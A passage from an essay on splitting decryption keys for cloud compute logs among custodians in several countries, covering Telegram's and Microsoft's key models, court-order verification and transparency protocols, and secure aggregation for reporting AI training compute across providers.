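Directions on Microsoft also warned that no American or European court had tested the trustee model, and none appears to have done so before the service closed. It is unclear whether an American judge could have made Microsoft change the software that T-Systems relied on.

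Microsoft closed the German cloud for commercial reasons. In August 2018 it announced it would stop taking new customers and open ordinary German data centres connected to its global network. It said customers' needs had changed and the German cloud's isolation made it less flexible and less consistent with Microsoft's other services. The service cost more than the standard cloud and got new features later. It shut down in October 2021. Deutsche Telekom's *Data protection and data stewardship in Microsoft online services* confirms that the trustee model is not available on the global platform.

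In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval. He answered under oath that he could not, but added that it had never happened.

Splitting log keys should cost customers much less than the German cloud did. That cloud had to run separately from the global one and involve T-Systems whenever maintenance touched live data. Custodians of a log key would handle only old records, so customers could keep using the same machines and software as everyone else.

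### Telegram's split keys

Telegram, a messaging service based in Dubai with more than a billion users, makes a bolder claim than Microsoft did. It stores ordinary "cloud chats" on its servers so that users can read them on any device. Optional "secret chats" are encrypted between the participants' devices, so Telegram has no readable copy.

Telegram says in its FAQ that different legal entities in different jurisdictions control the data centres that store cloud chats, and that it splits the decryption keys into parts and never keeps them in the same place as the data. It concludes that forcing it to give up any data would take "several court orders from different jurisdictions", and that this protects users even from a "block of like-minded countries".

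The FAQ does not name the entities or the countries, or give a threshold. It identifies Pavel Durov, who funded Telegram for most of its history, as the founder and chief executive. If he or his managers can tell every entity to use its part of the key, the entities are no more independent than a cloud company's subsidiaries.

Telegram users can open their old chats on a new phone and search millions of messages, which suggests that the company can decrypt cloud chats without asking several independent custodians for permission each time. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Telegram is not really an encrypted messaging app* (2024) that every group chat and the vast majority of one-to-one conversations are probably readable on Telegram's servers. Shelton also writes in *Telegram’s growing mountain of data requests* that the company can read conversations by default.

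Telegram's *Apple Privacy Labels Explained* makes the more modest and more believable claim that keeping the keys in other jurisdictions stops local engineers and intruders from reading user data. Police who raided one data centre would find only encrypted data, but the company could still decrypt it.

Telegram had also given in to individual governments before Durov's arrest. In 2022 the Delhi High Court ordered it to identify people who had shared a teacher's copyrighted study materials. Telegram argued that the data was in Singapore, whose privacy law forbade disclosure. The court rejected this argument, and Telegram handed over channel administrators' names, phone numbers and IP addresses. This seems hard to reconcile with Telegram's FAQ, which says a government can force disclosure only when an issue is "grave and universal enough" to satisfy several legal systems. The Delhi case was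 a copyright dispute in one court.

The same year, Der Spiegel reported that Telegram had given German police information about suspects in terrorism and child abuse cases. Android Central's *Telegram reportedly gives user data to German authorities* quoted Telegram's FAQ at the time, which said the company had disclosed "0 bytes of user data" to third parties. The current FAQ says "0 bytes of user messages".

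### What changed after Durov's arrest

French police arrested Durov on 24 August 2024 as he landed near Paris, partly because Telegram had refused to provide user data in a child abuse investigation. Judges kept him in France until March 2025. Investigators were still questioning him in July 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Дурова в четвертый раз допросили в Париже по делу 2024 года* (2026).

A month after the arrest, Telegram rewrote its privacy policy. Open Terms Archive's *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of terrorism* compares the two versions. Under the old version, Telegram might disclose a user's IP address and phone number if a court order confirmed that the user was a terror suspect. The new version covers suspects in any criminal case that involves a violation of Telegram's terms of service. Neither version mentions handing over messages.

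Telegram's own counts show how many users these disclosures affected:

| Period | Users affected, United States | Users affected, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | Not reported separately | 5,826 |
| January–September 2024 | 108 (14 requests) | – |
| October–December 2024 | 2,145 (886 requests) | – |
| January–March 2025 | 1,664 (576 requests) | 22,777 |

The American figures for 2024 come from 404 Media's *Telegram Hands U.S. Authorities Data on Thousands of Users*; the last-quarter figure is the full-year total minus the first nine months. The worldwide figures come from 404 Media's *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users*, and Shelton gives the number of American requests for early 2025. The average rose from 12 American users a month in the first nine months of 2024, which include five weeks after the arrest, to about 555 a month in early 2025.

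The figures are incomplete. SecurityWeek reports that two researchers had to crowdsource the data and had none for many countries. Moonlock's *Telegram shared user data with authorities* points out that the reports are difficult to verify and list only the number of requests and affected users in each country. The reports do not show how many requests Telegram refused.

Durov disputed that much had changed. He wrote in October 2024 that Telegram had been able to disclose criminals' IP addresses and phone numbers since 2018, and that European requests had risen because more authorities were using the correct channel. The worldwide count partly supports him, because Telegram disclosed data on thousands of users months before his arrest. 404 Media's *Telegram Confirms it Gave U.S. User Data to the Cops* also found that some American disclosures seemed to predate the arrest. But better use of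 a European channel cannot explain the American increase. The arrest probably made Telegram more willing to answer, which gave agencies more reason to ask.

There is no public evidence that Telegram has given a government the contents of a cloud chat, so its claim about messages remains untested. One order is enough to obtain phone numbers and IP addresses. *Here's What Telegram Giving Data to the U.S. Government Looks Like* (Cox, 2026) describes a letter in which Telegram gave American authorities a user's ID, phone number and IP address after an order under the Stored Communications Act. The user, Mahmoud Al-Muhtadi, allegedly took part in the October 7 attacks on Israel. Telegram wrote that it was providing the data "voluntarily" and did not accept that it was subject to American jurisdiction.

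Telegram can therefore still say that nobody forced it to hand over the data, but that helps the user little. The data also resembles the account details and IP addresses in a compute log.

### The European conditions

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has considered when splitting data between countries protects people. In July 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that companies sending personal data abroad may need to add safeguards if the destination's laws are too weak. The Board's Recommendations 01/2020 give examples of safeguards that work and some that don't. Use Case 5 covers data that a company splits between processors in different countries. The Board considers this effective if:

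- nobody can interpret a single piece, or link it to a person, without additional information
- each piece goes to a separate processor in a different jurisdiction
- any joint calculation reveals nothing new to the processors, and is secure even if some of them cheat
- the company has analysed what the authorities in those countries may already know, and found that they could not use it to link the pieces to anyone
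- there is no evidence that the authorities cooperate in a way that would let them reassemble the data and use it in breach of the essence of people's fundamental rights
- no country's authorities have the power to obtain the pieces held in all the other countries.

These conditions apply only to the personal data in a compute log, such as employees' names, sign-in addresses and identity documents, not to facts about a company. The Board wrote them for data that processors work on, but they are also useful for testing a split key. Shamir shares easily meet the first and fourth conditions, though readable labels on the encrypted records could still identify someone.

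The condition about cooperation is much harder to meet. It allows some police cooperation, such as a joint fraud investigation that respects the suspect's rights. But a company can only look for public evidence, and intelligence agencies keep many of their arrangements secret, so finding no sign of cooperation between two agencies is only weak evidence that there is none.

The Board also refers to access to all the pieces, which fits a scheme that needs every piece to recover the logs. With a 3-of-5 threshold, three cooperating countries are enough, so a provider applying the condition properly would have to consider all ten possible groups of three.

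The last condition excludes a scheme in which one American company owns all the custodians, because the CLOUD Act would give American courts authority over every share.

### Choosing the threshold

A simple calculation shows how the tradeoff between protection from governments and the risk of a lockout depends on the threshold. All the probabilities in it are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

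The earlier example gave each custodian in one country a 20% chance of resisting an order. Suppose that putting the custodians in different countries reverses the odds, so that a government has a 20% chance of compelling each one, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it opens the log if it compels three, four or five:

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 \approx 0.058$$

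Now add a 10% chance of a single event that compels all five at once, such as a court order against a company that owns them all. The government's chance of success becomes

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.058 \approx 0.15$$

To estimate availability, we assume each custodian has a 95% chance of being able to help when someone has a legitimate reason to open a record. The table compares the possible thresholds.

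| Custodians needed | Government opens the log, independent custodians | Same, with a 10% chance of a shared event | Custodians can open a record when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 34% | 99.997% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 15% | 99.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 11% | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 10% | 77% |

With a shared risk of 10%, no threshold can bring the government's chance of getting the records below 10%, so a 4-of-5 rule is less attractive than it would be if the custodians were independent. Halving that risk to 5% under a 3-of-5 rule would protect the records about as well as moving to 4-of-5, and the custodians could still open them 99.9% of the time.

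A 5-of-5 rule would fail almost a quarter of the time. Some failures would only mean waiting for a custodian to fix a server, but a lost share would make the logs permanently unreadable, as happened to the cryptographers' society's votes in 2025.

Adding custodians can both lower the government's success rate and raise availability. Under the same assumptions, a 4-of-7 rule gives a government success rate of 3.3%, if outcomes are independent, and availability of 99.98%. It also requires finding suitable organisations in two additional suitable countries.

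The investigating government can compel a custodian in its own country far more easily than one abroad. If it is certain to get one of the five shares at home, its chance of getting the three it needs rises from 5.8% to 18%. If it is certain to get two, the chance is 49%. So a provider that expects most requests to come from its own government should put at most one custodian in that country, and preferably none.

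### What can reach several custodians at once

The most obvious reason custodians in different countries might all comply at once is that they share an owner. Telegram's separate legal entities may be in separate countries, but one order to their owner, or one decision by the owner, can affect all of them. A common funder could have a similar effect by threatening to stop paying custodians that refuse to cooperate.

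An arrest can have the same effect as a shared owner, because it pressures the person who makes the decisions. France arrested Durov over its own investigations, but American agencies also got far more data from Telegram afterwards. Other governments can apply similar pressure. Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026) reports that Russia's FSB security service charged Durov in absentia with assisting terrorist activity, and that 16 countries have restricted access to Telegram.

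If a compute provider's chief executive has no power over the custodians, arresting the executive would not let a government read old logs, but it might persuade the provider to stop encrypting new ones. The custodians should also have separate managers, and anyone who sits on the boards of two custodians would be an obvious target for government pressure.

Treaties can let one country's authorities obtain data held in another. Because the EU's e-Evidence orders work across borders, custodians in France, Germany and Spain could be less independent than they appear. Britain and the United States also have a CLOUD Act agreement on direct requests for data. Intelligence alliances such as the Five Eyes may matter more, because their members can help each other without a public court case.

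Choosing countries that distrust each other reduces this risk but can put custodians under a hostile government's control. A custodian in China might ignore an American order, but it would have to obey a Chinese one. A hostile government that controlled three of five custodians could open every log and block every legitimate disclosure.

Shared software is easy to overlook because the custodians may otherwise have nothing in common. If all five run the same program, its supplier could copy all five shares with one secret change. Intelligence agencies have used a supplier this way before. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, and they rigged machines so that they could read the messages. Even governments that were enemies shared this weakness because they bought from the same company.

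A software fault can also take all the custodians offline at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. If all the custodians installed such an update on the same day, they could not meet any threshold. They could reduce the risk by installing updates at different times and checking that each update matches published source code.

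A 3-of-5 scheme needs at least three different programs, so that the provider can limit each to two custodians. With only two programs, at least three custodians would have to run the same one. With a limit of two, no single supplier could steal enough shares to open a log, and a fault in any one program would leave at least three custodians working. The same limit works for each owner, country and group of closely allied countries.

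## Approving and recording each disclosure

A custody scheme needs a procedure for opening logs when a valid order arrives, because the logs would be useless if custodians never released them. It also needs a way to show afterwards whether anyone opened a log without a valid order.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose investigators believe that someone used the 20,000 rented chips to attack a hospital's network in the first week of March. They want the renting company's seven daily usage records for that week. The provider encrypted each record with a separate log key, and any three of the five custodians can together decrypt those keys.

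| Step | Who can refuse, and why | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The agency names the customer, the dates and the type of record | The agency's lawyers, if the request has no legal basis | The agency drops or rewrites the request |
| A judge signs an order | The judge, if the evidence is too weak or the dates too broad | The agency adds evidence, narrows the request or appeals |
| The provider hands over the seven encrypted records and their encrypted keys | The provider, if the order is invalid, too broad or unduly burdensome | The judge upholds, narrows or cancels the order |
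| The agency posts an entry in a public log | The log's operator, who has no good ground but could fail to post it | The custodians wait until the entry appears |
| Each custodian checks the order, its scope and the entry | Any custodian, if the signature is false, the order has expired or a record falls outside it | The agency corrects the mistake, tries another custodian or asks a court to enforce the order |
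| Three custodians each return seven partial results, encrypted so that only the agency can read them | A custodian whose own country's law forbids it to help | The agency turns to the remaining custodians |
| The agency combines the 21 results and reads seven days of records | Nobody | – |
| The customer learns of the disclosure | A judge, if notice would endanger someone or the investigation | The notice waits until the secrecy period ends |

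The public entry comes before decryption because the agency has little reason to cooperate once it has the data. The agency never receives a key share, so it cannot go on to read the record for 8 March. The custodians see the labels on the encrypted records but not their contents.

An agency with a subpoena could bypass the judge, since a contract between a provider and its custodians cannot change the law. Custodians can object in court, but they may have to comply in the meantime. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Twitter had no right to withhold an account's data while it contested a non-disclosure order, and upheld a contempt penalty for the delay. A custodian that withheld its partial results to warn the customer first could face the same penalty.

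### What a custodian can check

A custodian can check an order's form by confirming that a real judge signed it, that it is still in force, and that it covers the records requested. Judging its merits would mean deciding whether the evidence justified issuing it.

Companies that receive American orders for data mostly check the formalities. Ukani, Greer and colleagues (2026) interviewed judges, court clerks, federal agents and the staff who handle orders at large service providers for *WarrInt*. A provider's review usually takes less than ten minutes. Staff check the signature, the date, the address and whether this kind of order covers the data requested. They may also object that a request is too broad.

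Custodians usually can't call the court to verify an order, because courts seal most criminal orders and clerks may not discuss sealed ones. An ordinary digital signature wouldn't remain valid, because clerks add case numbers and stamps after the judge signs, and people print and rescan the documents.

Some people forge legal orders to get private information. In September 2023 Verizon gave a woman's address to her stalker after receiving a fake search warrant, and online sellers offer to impersonate police for $100–250. Insiders forge orders too. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on someone she was romantically interested in.

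Ukani and colleagues built a system whose verification data is meant to survive printing and faxing. It detected every forgery in their tests, but it would not detect that an agent had lied to a judge to get a genuine order.

Custodians could demand a simpler signed statement from the court, listing only the account, the dates and the type of record. Their software could compare the statement with the labels on the encrypted records and automatically reject the record for 8 March.

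Software cannot judge whether a warrant is justified, and human custodians would struggle to, because the company normally doesn't receive the sworn statement in which an agent explains the evidence to the judge. A second review could still be worthwhile, because judges make mistakes. *Unwarranted Warrants* (2025) examined a random sample of warrants in Utah and found cases where the judge's review had clearly failed. A custodian without the sworn statement would miss most such failures, but could still notice that an order covers a year of records about a one-day attack and ask the judge to reconsider.

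### Orders that a court cannot later rewrite

In 2014 the White House planned to leave Americans' phone records with the phone companies and require the National Security Agency to get a court order for access. The computer scientists Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh designed a protocol for this kind of access. *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, a blog post from the Princeton research centre CITP, summarises the protocol.

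The protocol has three main parties: a data source such as a phone company, an investigator, and a court. It works as follows:

1. The court issues an order for a record and publishes a sealed version of the order.
2. The investigator can read the record only if the order is valid and the sealed version is public.
3. If someone later challenges the order, the court unseals it, and everyone can see which record it covered.

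The sealed version has to hide the order while preventing the court from substituting another one later. Cryptographers call this a commitment. A simple way to make one is to hash the order $m$ together with a long random number $\omega$:

$$c = H(m \,\|\, \omega)$$

The court publishes $c$ and keeps $m$ and $\omega$ secret. Outsiders cannot test guesses about the order, because they would also have to guess the random number. When the court reveals both, anyone can recompute $c$ and confirm that the order has not changed.

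The data source may not learn which record the investigator read. Hiding the record reduces the risk of a leak, but it would also stop custodians from checking for themselves that the order covers it. They would have to rely on a zero-knowledge proof instead.

The protocol ensures that an investigator can't read a record without leaving evidence of the order, but it doesn't prevent bad orders, so somebody still has to suspect a problem and challenge it. The "court" in the protocol doesn't have to be an actual court. In CITP's example, it is a senior FBI official who approves a national security letter for an FBI agent. A comment under the post, signed Richard Stallman, objects that a state can label a whistleblower a criminal and then get a valid warrant.

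Kroll, Felten and Boneh tested one of their more advanced versions and found it reasonably fast for data covering a whole country. Much of its audit log is encrypted with an escrow key, which also needs protection. Whoever holds that key could read a history of government surveillance, so designers of a custody scheme would probably want to split the key too.

### Publishing evidence of secret orders

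Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, proposed that courts publish a cover sheet for every sealed surveillance order. The sheet would include facts such as the suspected crime and how long the order would stay secret. Judges often forget to unseal orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent.

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, built a cryptographic version of his idea. Everyone involved posts to a public, append-only ledger:

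- The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which its secrecy ends.
- The agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order.
- The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof that the order covered all of it.

If the judge does not reveal the order when the secrecy period ends, the ledger shows that the date has passed.

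The simplest proof shows that someone knows what is inside their own commitment, and so could reveal it later. Another shows that two commitments contain the same thing, for example that the account an agency asked about is the one a judge approved. Because this second proof links a request to a particular order, Frankle and colleagues also built a proof that a request matches one of up to 1,000 orders without revealing which.

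The judges also jointly calculate national statistics, such as the number of orders issued to Google. Each judge splits their own figure into twelve shares and sends one to each of twelve regional appeals courts. The courts compute the total without seeing any judge's figure, provided that at least one court keeps its shares secret.

| Task | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Size of one proof | 287 bytes |
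| Creating a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that two commitments match | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 commitments | 338 milliseconds |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |

Without the appeals courts, adding up figures from 300 judges took nearly eight minutes. Counting how many judges had exceeded a set number of orders was much slower, taking tens of minutes in large tests. The team simulated the courts on a single 16-core computer with random data, and the 20-second figure excludes the time judges need to send in their shares. Even if a real system took a hundred times as long, it would be fast enough for statistics published once or twice a year.

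The system relies on judges to follow the protocol. It can expose an agency that asks for more than the order allows, because the company sees the request and can report it. But if the agency and the company collude, they can post nothing to the ledger, or post false records that match. Frankle and colleagues suggest that judges check the ledger whenever disclosed data appears as evidence, but this doesn't help with intelligence that is never used in court.

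Split custody would make that collusion harder, because a provider could not secretly unseal its logs for an agency unless three custodians joined in.

The courts are far from running such a system. In 2018, MIT CSAIL, the team's computer science laboratory, said the researchers were exploring a prototype with federal judges. Eight years later, Ukani and colleagues describe courts where some judges still sign in ink and many districts require sealed documents to be filed on paper because they worry about the electronic filing system's security.

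### Refusing to decrypt without a log entry

Frankle and colleagues' ledger records disclosures but cannot prevent unrecorded ones. Transparent decryption lets someone get the data only if the disclosure is recorded. *Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) proposed a version that relies on a trusted hardware device. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) describes a version in which several trustees hold shares of the decryption key, as custodians would.

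The public log is a hash tree, and a single hash at its root serves as a fingerprint of every entry. Each trustee stores the last root hash it saw, $h$, along with its key share and a signing key. An agency that wants a record sends its request together with the log's new root hash, $h'$, and two proofs:

1. The request is in the log that has the root hash $h'$.
2. That log contains everything in the log with root hash $h$, in the same order, plus any new entries.

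If both proofs are correct, the trustee returns its partial result and replaces $h$ with $h'$. Otherwise it returns nothing. The second proof prevents the log's operator from deleting an entry after the trustee has acted on it.

The operator might still show the trustees a log that contains the request and show the customer one that omits it. To detect this, the customer sends a trustee a random number, and the trustee signs it together with its current root hash. The random number shows that the answer is fresh, and the customer can check that the hash belongs to the log the operator showed them. With a 3-of-5 threshold, a customer should ask three trustees, because any three include at least one that took part in the decryption.

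Cheval and colleagues checked the design with ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols. They proved that if an honest person encrypts a secret and someone else later learns it, the first person will find the decryption request in the log, provided they can obtain the log and its proofs are correct. Nobody has to trust the log's operator. A customer who cannot get a consistent copy of the log should assume that someone has decrypted the data.

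The proof assumes that trustees decrypt only when their checks succeed and that whoever encrypts the data is honest. For compute logs, the provider does the encrypting, and if it keeps a readable copy, it can hand that copy over without creating any entry.

The basic design also has no role for a judge. A trustee would decrypt any request that appeared in the log, including one from a thief. Cheval and colleagues note that designers could add a check on who is asking, and a custody scheme would need that check.

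*Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical* (Li, Li and colleagues) puts the trustee inside confidential computing hardware. Attackers have broken such hardware before, so the hardware holds only part of the key, and users can test whether someone has compromised it. With 300,000 log entries, decryption took about 5.5 milliseconds, and identifying someone who had decrypted data improperly took up to 69 milliseconds. These speeds should be fast enough for compute logs, which custodians would rarely open.

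### Custodians who cooperate in secret

Any three custodians who control their own shares can ignore the public log and decrypt whatever they like. Ordinary threshold decryption leaves no trace of this. In the earlier example with the secret 11, the first and second custodians recover the same number as the second and third, so someone who later finds the key on an agency's computer cannot tell which pair leaked it.

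Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, point out that this makes selling the key a "risk-free profit". In their scheme, each custodian's share leaves a mark on any decoder built with it. A decoder is a program or device that decrypts records without further help. An investigator who obtains one can feed it specially prepared ciphertexts and use its responses to identify at least one of the custodians who built it.

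Finding one colluding custodian may not be enough. If three colluded and the scheme replaces only one of them, the other two need just one new recruit. *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Zhandry, 2026) studies how to catch many of the colluders at once.

The early schemes also gave the tracing key to a single authority, which could refuse to investigate its friends. *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption* (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2025) removes the need for that authority. Other researchers are working on cases where colluders try to frame an honest custodian or sell a decoder that needs some help from honest custodians.

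Tracing does little to catch custodians who secretly disclose records to a government. It requires access to the decoder, and an agency that had one would keep it in a secure building. If three custodians decrypt a single record and email the contents, there is no decoder to test.

Locking the shares in hardware that checks the public log before every decryption would give better protection, because the custodians could not bypass the check without breaking the hardware. Courts could also refuse to admit compute logs as evidence unless the public log had a matching entry. This would remove the benefit of secret cooperation, at least in criminal cases.

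### Non-disclosure orders and the public log

With the simplest form of transparent decryption, a suspect would learn about an investigation immediately. A custody scheme could instead post a cryptographic commitment, so the public would see that someone's log was opened but not whose.

Even that may reveal too much. Frankle and colleagues warn that in an area with little crime, a criminal group might be alerted if it learned that a particular judge had approved surveillance. A compute provider with only a few very large customers has the same problem. If the custodians open ten logs a year, they can't hide one order among 1,000 others. Several providers could share one public log, or the custodians could post dummy entries on a fixed schedule and publish the true total once a year.

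Non-disclosure orders in criminal cases often have an end date. The order in the Twitter case lasted 180 days, and the government could ask for another 180. Judges sometimes refuse these orders. In 2018 a federal court in New York rejected one because the government had said only in general terms that secrecy was necessary. But much of the data collected under foreign intelligence law may stay secret permanently.

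Custodians could reduce the damage from forgotten secrecy orders by preparing a notice to the customer at the time of each disclosure and scheduling it to go out when the secrecy period ends. A judge who wanted more time would have to post an extension, and the public could count the extensions.

A judge might also forbid the custodians to post anything, even a commitment. If their hardware cannot decrypt without an entry, they could not decrypt without breaking that order until someone changed the software, and a court might order them to change it. The custodians could stop signing the log's root hash, which would lead customers to assume a secret disclosure, but the government would probably argue that stopping also breaks the order. No court appears to have decided whether it does.

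The release procedure doesn't need to be secret. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) argues that surveillance should follow public, unclassified procedures, even when the targets are secret. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) shows how a government that also keeps its rules secret could use zero-knowledge proofs to demonstrate that its secret records comply with them. The public would then know that officials had followed the rules, but could not judge whether the rules were acceptable. A custody scheme can avoid this problem by publishing its rules in full.

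### Unelected custodians

The custodians are unelected, but three of the five could stop an order that a judge has approved. Letting them rule on the merits would be open to serious objection, because private organisations would then be overruling courts. The objection is much weaker if custodians check only the form and scope of an order, take any other challenge to a judge, and obey the final decision, which is how a provider can already contest an order.

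More objections might also improve the law. Frankle and colleagues relay Smith's explanation that few surveillance orders reach an appeals court because targets don't know about them, companies save money by cooperating, and agencies avoid appeals that might set an unfavourable precedent. Judges who issue the orders therefore have "literally no appellate guidance". A custodian with a duty to raise good objections would bring some of these orders before higher courts.

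Foreign custodians are harder to defend, because the judge who approved the order may have no way to compel them. Investigators face the same difficulty with evidence that was always abroad, but this evidence was within the court's reach until the provider gave the key shares to foreigners. A legislature could reasonably ban the arrangement on the ground that a company should not be able to put its own business records beyond a court's reach.

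### Defendants and victims

Suppose prosecutors use the seven records they obtained to charge one of the renting company's engineers with the hospital attack. She thinks the records from February would show that an intruder had already taken over her account. American prosecutors must disclose evidence in their possession that favours the defence. But they have no general duty to look for more, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, so her lawyer has to find the February records.

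The essay describes companies that cite the Stored Communications Act to resist defence subpoenas. That argument should matter less for compute logs than for emails, because the Act allows providers to give customer records, as opposed to the content of communications, to people outside government. The engineer's main problem would be where the custodians are located.

If only one of the five custodians is in the United States, a defendant needs at least two foreign custodians to cooperate. Prosecutors can get help abroad through mutual legal assistance treaties, but nearly all American treaties exclude defendants. She would have to use letters rogatory, which are formal requests that pass from an American court through the State Department, an embassy and two ministries abroad to a foreign court. That court can refuse, and the process often takes a year or more. Splitting a key between countries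 to restrain the government could therefore hurt defendants more than prosecutors.

The Justice Department has defended the difference by arguing that other countries might not sign treaties that helped defendants, that defendants already have their own records, and that letters rogatory are good enough. Courts have consistently upheld the arrangement, although a few trial judges have pressured prosecutors to send treaty requests for the defence.

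The Knight essay proposes that courts read the CLOUD Act as allowing defendants to subpoena American companies for data stored abroad. That reading would not help the engineer if the provider could produce only encrypted records. It would be better for the provider's contracts to require custodians to treat a court order obtained by a defendant like one obtained by a prosecutor. Treaties would not normally stop a private custodian from agreeing to this, because they limit what governments must do for each other.

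Her lawyer will want to see the order and the sworn statement behind it. If the judge posted commitments to both in the public log when signing the order, the lawyer can also confirm that nobody rewrote them after the arrest, which defendants cannot do today.

The hospital is in a weaker position than either side. If the police decline to investigate, it has to file a civil lawsuit and persuade a judge to order the records opened, possibly before it knows which company rented the chips. It would also need letters rogatory to get records from foreign custodians, unless the custodians' contracts covered civil orders. A competitor could abuse such a clause by filing a weak lawsuit to see a rival's usage, so the judge should read the records first and pass on only what the case requires.

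## Answering regulators' questions without opening individual logs

A regulator may need only a number, such as how much compute a country's hospitals rented last year, or a yes or no, such as whether a company has crossed a reporting threshold. If custodians had to decrypt usage records to answer, they would also reveal sign-in times, network addresses and much else the regulator hadn't asked about. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues) calls this the bundling problem and gives the example of a driving licence, which proves that someone is old enough to enter a bar but also shows their height and eye colour.

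Custodians can answer a regulator's question by calculating with their shares of the logs, so that only the answer becomes readable. Appeals courts do the same with judges' figures in Frankle and colleagues' system.

### A training run split among three providers

Banks must report certain large transactions, so some money launderers split a large payment into several small ones, which is called structuring. Heim and colleagues worry that AI developers could similarly spread a training run over several compute providers, so that no provider sees enough to report it. A provider can easily add up a customer's use across its own data centres, but to add it up across companies, rival providers would have to exchange customer information, which is commercially sensitive and may raise antitrust problems.

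Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold would make this evasion difficult. Each new generation of leading models generally takes about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is set just above what today's models take, a developer would need more than ten large providers to hide a next-generation model. But two or three providers would be enough to hide a run only slightly over the threshold.

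Suppose the threshold is 10, in units of $10^{24}$ operations, which matches the EU's figure of $10^{25}$. Providers A, B and C have recorded 6, 5 and 4 units for the same customer. Each provider splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it modulo 101, and sends one to each of three custodians. Provider A might send 40, 70 and 98, which add up to 208 and leave a remainder of 6 when the total is divided by 101.

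| | Figure | Custodian 1 | Custodian 2 | Custodian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 6 | 40 | 70 | 98 |
| Provider B | 5 | 12 | 33 | 61 |
| Provider C | 4 | 90 | 8 | 7 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 15 | 41 | 10 | 65 |

Each custodian adds up the numbers it received and gives the regulator only the sum. The regulator calculates $41 + 10 + 65 = 116 \equiv 15 \pmod{101}$ and learns that the customer is over the threshold, but not how much the customer used at each provider.

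Custodian 1 has seen 40, 12 and 90, and can't learn anything about the three providers' figures from them. Even if custodians 1 and 2 compare their numbers, provider A's figure could still be anything from 0 to 100, depending on the share they haven't seen. The providers can learn more if the regulator publishes the total. Provider A can subtract its own 6 to find that the other two recorded 9 between them, and A and B together can work out that C recorded 4.

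This simple method needs all three custodians. Custodians can add Shamir shares in the same way, so a real scheme could use those and still work if one custodian were missing.

### Testing the threshold without revealing the total

The regulator only needed to know whether the total was at least 10, but it learned the exact figure. The custodians cannot answer the narrower question by looking at 41, 10 and 65, because the size of a share says nothing about the size of the total. They need a further protocol, such as this one:

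1. A separate party picks a random mask, say 30, and prepares a table with entries numbered 0 to 100. Entries 30 to 39 contain 0, because they correspond to totals of 0 to 9. All the others contain 1. The party splits the mask and every entry into shares for the custodians.
2. Each custodian adds its share of the mask to its sum and publishes the result. The three results add up to $15 + 30 = 45$, which reveals nothing about the total to anyone who doesn't know the mask.
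3. The custodians publish their shares of entry 45. These add up to 1, so the total is at least 10.

The custodians need a new mask and table for each test. Whoever prepared them could work out the total from the published 45, so the custodians might prefer to prepare them jointly, which takes more computation. With realistic numbers the table would be far too long, so a technique called function secret sharing replaces it with short keys.

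### Who the customer is, and whether providers tell the truth

The calculation works only if the providers know that they are serving the same customer. A developer could rent from A under its own name, from B through a subsidiary and from C through a front company, and the custodians would calculate three separate totals that each looked harmless. Heim and colleagues suggest checking who ultimately owns a customer, as banks do for high-risk customers. They think this is manageable because few customers rent enough compute to warrant the checks, but websites already offer AI-generated photographs of fake identity documents, which could help customers evade them.

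Asking about one customer tells every provider that the regulator is interested in that customer. To avoid this, providers could submit shares every month for every company on a common list, using shares of zero for companies they don't serve. The custodians could not tell which figures were zero.

A provider might also send false figures. If A sent shares that added up to 95 instead of 6, the total would be $95 + 5 + 4 = 104 \equiv 3 \pmod{101}$. One provider could therefore conceal its own figure and most of what the others had reported.

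Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017), in *Prio*, developed a way to reject such impossible figures without reading the valid ones. Suppose the highest permitted figure is 31, which takes five binary digits. The provider sends shares of its figure $x$ and of the digits $\beta_0$ to $\beta_4$, together with a proof that

$$x = \sum_{i=0}^{4} 2^i \beta_i \quad \text{and} \quad \beta_i(\beta_i - 1) = 0 \text{ for every } i$$

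The second equation is true only if each digit is 0 or 1. The custodians use their shares to check the proof and exchange only a few hundred bytes. The false 95 would fail this check. Three figures of at most 31 add up to at most 93, so the total cannot wrap around at 101.

A provider could still report 1 instead of 6, because the proof shows only that the figure is possible. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and an AI developer have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports if they are the same firm or close partners. The scheme could require the provider to prove that its shares match the usage record it sealed at the time. To lie, the provider would then need to have falsified the record before anyone asked about it, and the invoice might contradict the false record.

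Prio also requires every server to calculate honestly to guarantee a correct total, though one honest server is enough to keep the inputs secret. If custodian 3 reported 54 instead of 65, the regulator would get a total of 4 and have no reason to suspect a problem.

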